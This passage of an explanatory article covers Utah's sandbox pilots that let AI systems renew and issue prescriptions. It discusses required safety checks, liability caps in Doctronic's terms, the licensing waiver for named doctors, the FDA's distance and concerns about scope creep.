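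Under these rules, the chatbot would ask the man specifically about drugs like ibuprofen, and he would be much more likely to remember taking them than if it asked about "other medicines". The required laboratory tests would show that his kidneys are failing. The memorandum would also require visits and tests for people taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salts, and regular visits for people taking the steroid prednisone long term. It would forbid the AI to renew short courses of steroids on its own.

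The rules are sensible, but they reduce the benefit of AI renewal. A patient who needs blood tests and a doctor's visit twice a year could get the prescription renewed at those visits, so the AI would mainly help with gaps between them. But for a statin or a hay fever spray, it could replace a visit that achieves little.

It is unclear how many of the demands have taken effect. In its published answer about changes to Doctronic's contract, the office lists the new count for phase 2 and the two deleted ingredients, but not the checks for blood thinners. Doctronic may have adopted the checks without a change to the contract.

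### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can identify one person who is licensed, regulated and insured. Jaiswal and colleagues count five parties in an automated renewal: the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch of cases, the state, the pharmacy, and the patient who clicked to accept the terms. Each can blame another. The pharmacist can say the prescription was valid, and the company can say the patient didn't mention taking ibuprofen.

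The state replies that every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, who counts as its prescriber. Companies in the sandbox must also insure themselves against AI errors or set aside their own money to cover them. The reply is convincing in phase 1, because a doctor has approved the renewal. In phase 3, the doctor named on the man's prescription would probably never have seen his case.

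The agreement also makes the named doctor less accountable. The licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. In its public answers, the office says that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this promise. There is a good reason for the promise, since few doctors would lend their names if they could lose their licence over one error they never saw. But with less risk to their licence, doctors have less reason to be careful, and patients have to rely on the courts.

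Doctronic's terms of service made that harder as well. According to the May memorandum, they disclaimed liability for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200, which would cover little of a hospital stay for internal bleeding. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and exempt the pilot's renewals from the other two.

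At the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still reported that the terms included a liability cap, a denial of any doctor-patient relationship and compulsory individual arbitration, although they may have read the terms some time earlier. The office now states that sandbox companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Mello said the courts have not decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. A patient who sued would face the same questions about duty and defective products as a user of a legal chatbot, but a physical injury would help the patient's case.

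### The FDA keeps its distance

States license doctors, while the federal FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic treats its AI as part of medical practice, which would leave its regulation to the states. Some experts told Perrone that the AI falls under the FDA's authority because it makes decisions about care. Oskowitz said the company tries "not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," and the company would not say whether it had asked for the agency's permission.

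An FDA spokesperson said in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and spoke of encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Perrone described the FDA's approach as hands-off, at least under the current administration. Utah's agreement cannot change federal law, and it makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs.

In phase 1, Doctronic can argue that its AI falls under the FDA's exception for advice to health professionals, because a doctor approves each renewal. That argument would be much harder to make in phase 2, when prescriptions go straight to the pharmacy. Unless the FDA acts, a state office will have decided on its own when AI may prescribe without a doctor.

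### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has approved other pilots without waiting for Doctronic's results. Legion Health and August AI are also allowed to renew prescriptions, from lists that range from about 20 to 200 drugs. The state excludes controlled substances from every list. One of the pilots requires immediate review by a clinician if there are signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce.

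In October 2026 the state also let an AI issue first prescriptions. Nolla Health's system is allowed to diagnose mild acne and recommend creams or gels from an approved list, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). A second company, Expect Fitness, may assess women after childbirth and give them physiotherapy exercises. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports both pilots and the state's plan to have outside evaluators examine new proposals.

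A first prescription is a bigger legal step than a renewal because no doctor has already made the diagnosis, but the medical risk in this case is probably smaller. If Nolla's AI mistakes another rash for acne and the doctor misses it, the patient may use the wrong cream and have sore skin for some weeks. If Doctronic wrongly renews apixaban, the patient could bleed to death. The state's principle is to demand more evidence where a wrong answer does more harm and is harder to undo, which suggests regulating by drug rather than by whether the prescription is new.

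Mello worried most about "scope creep", in which a state approves one modest use of AI and soon has much larger ones. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss, and Oskowitz imagines AI ordering and interpreting tests so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services outright. Their bills are based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. If the bills pass, companies in those states could get permanent permission for work that Utah is still testing.
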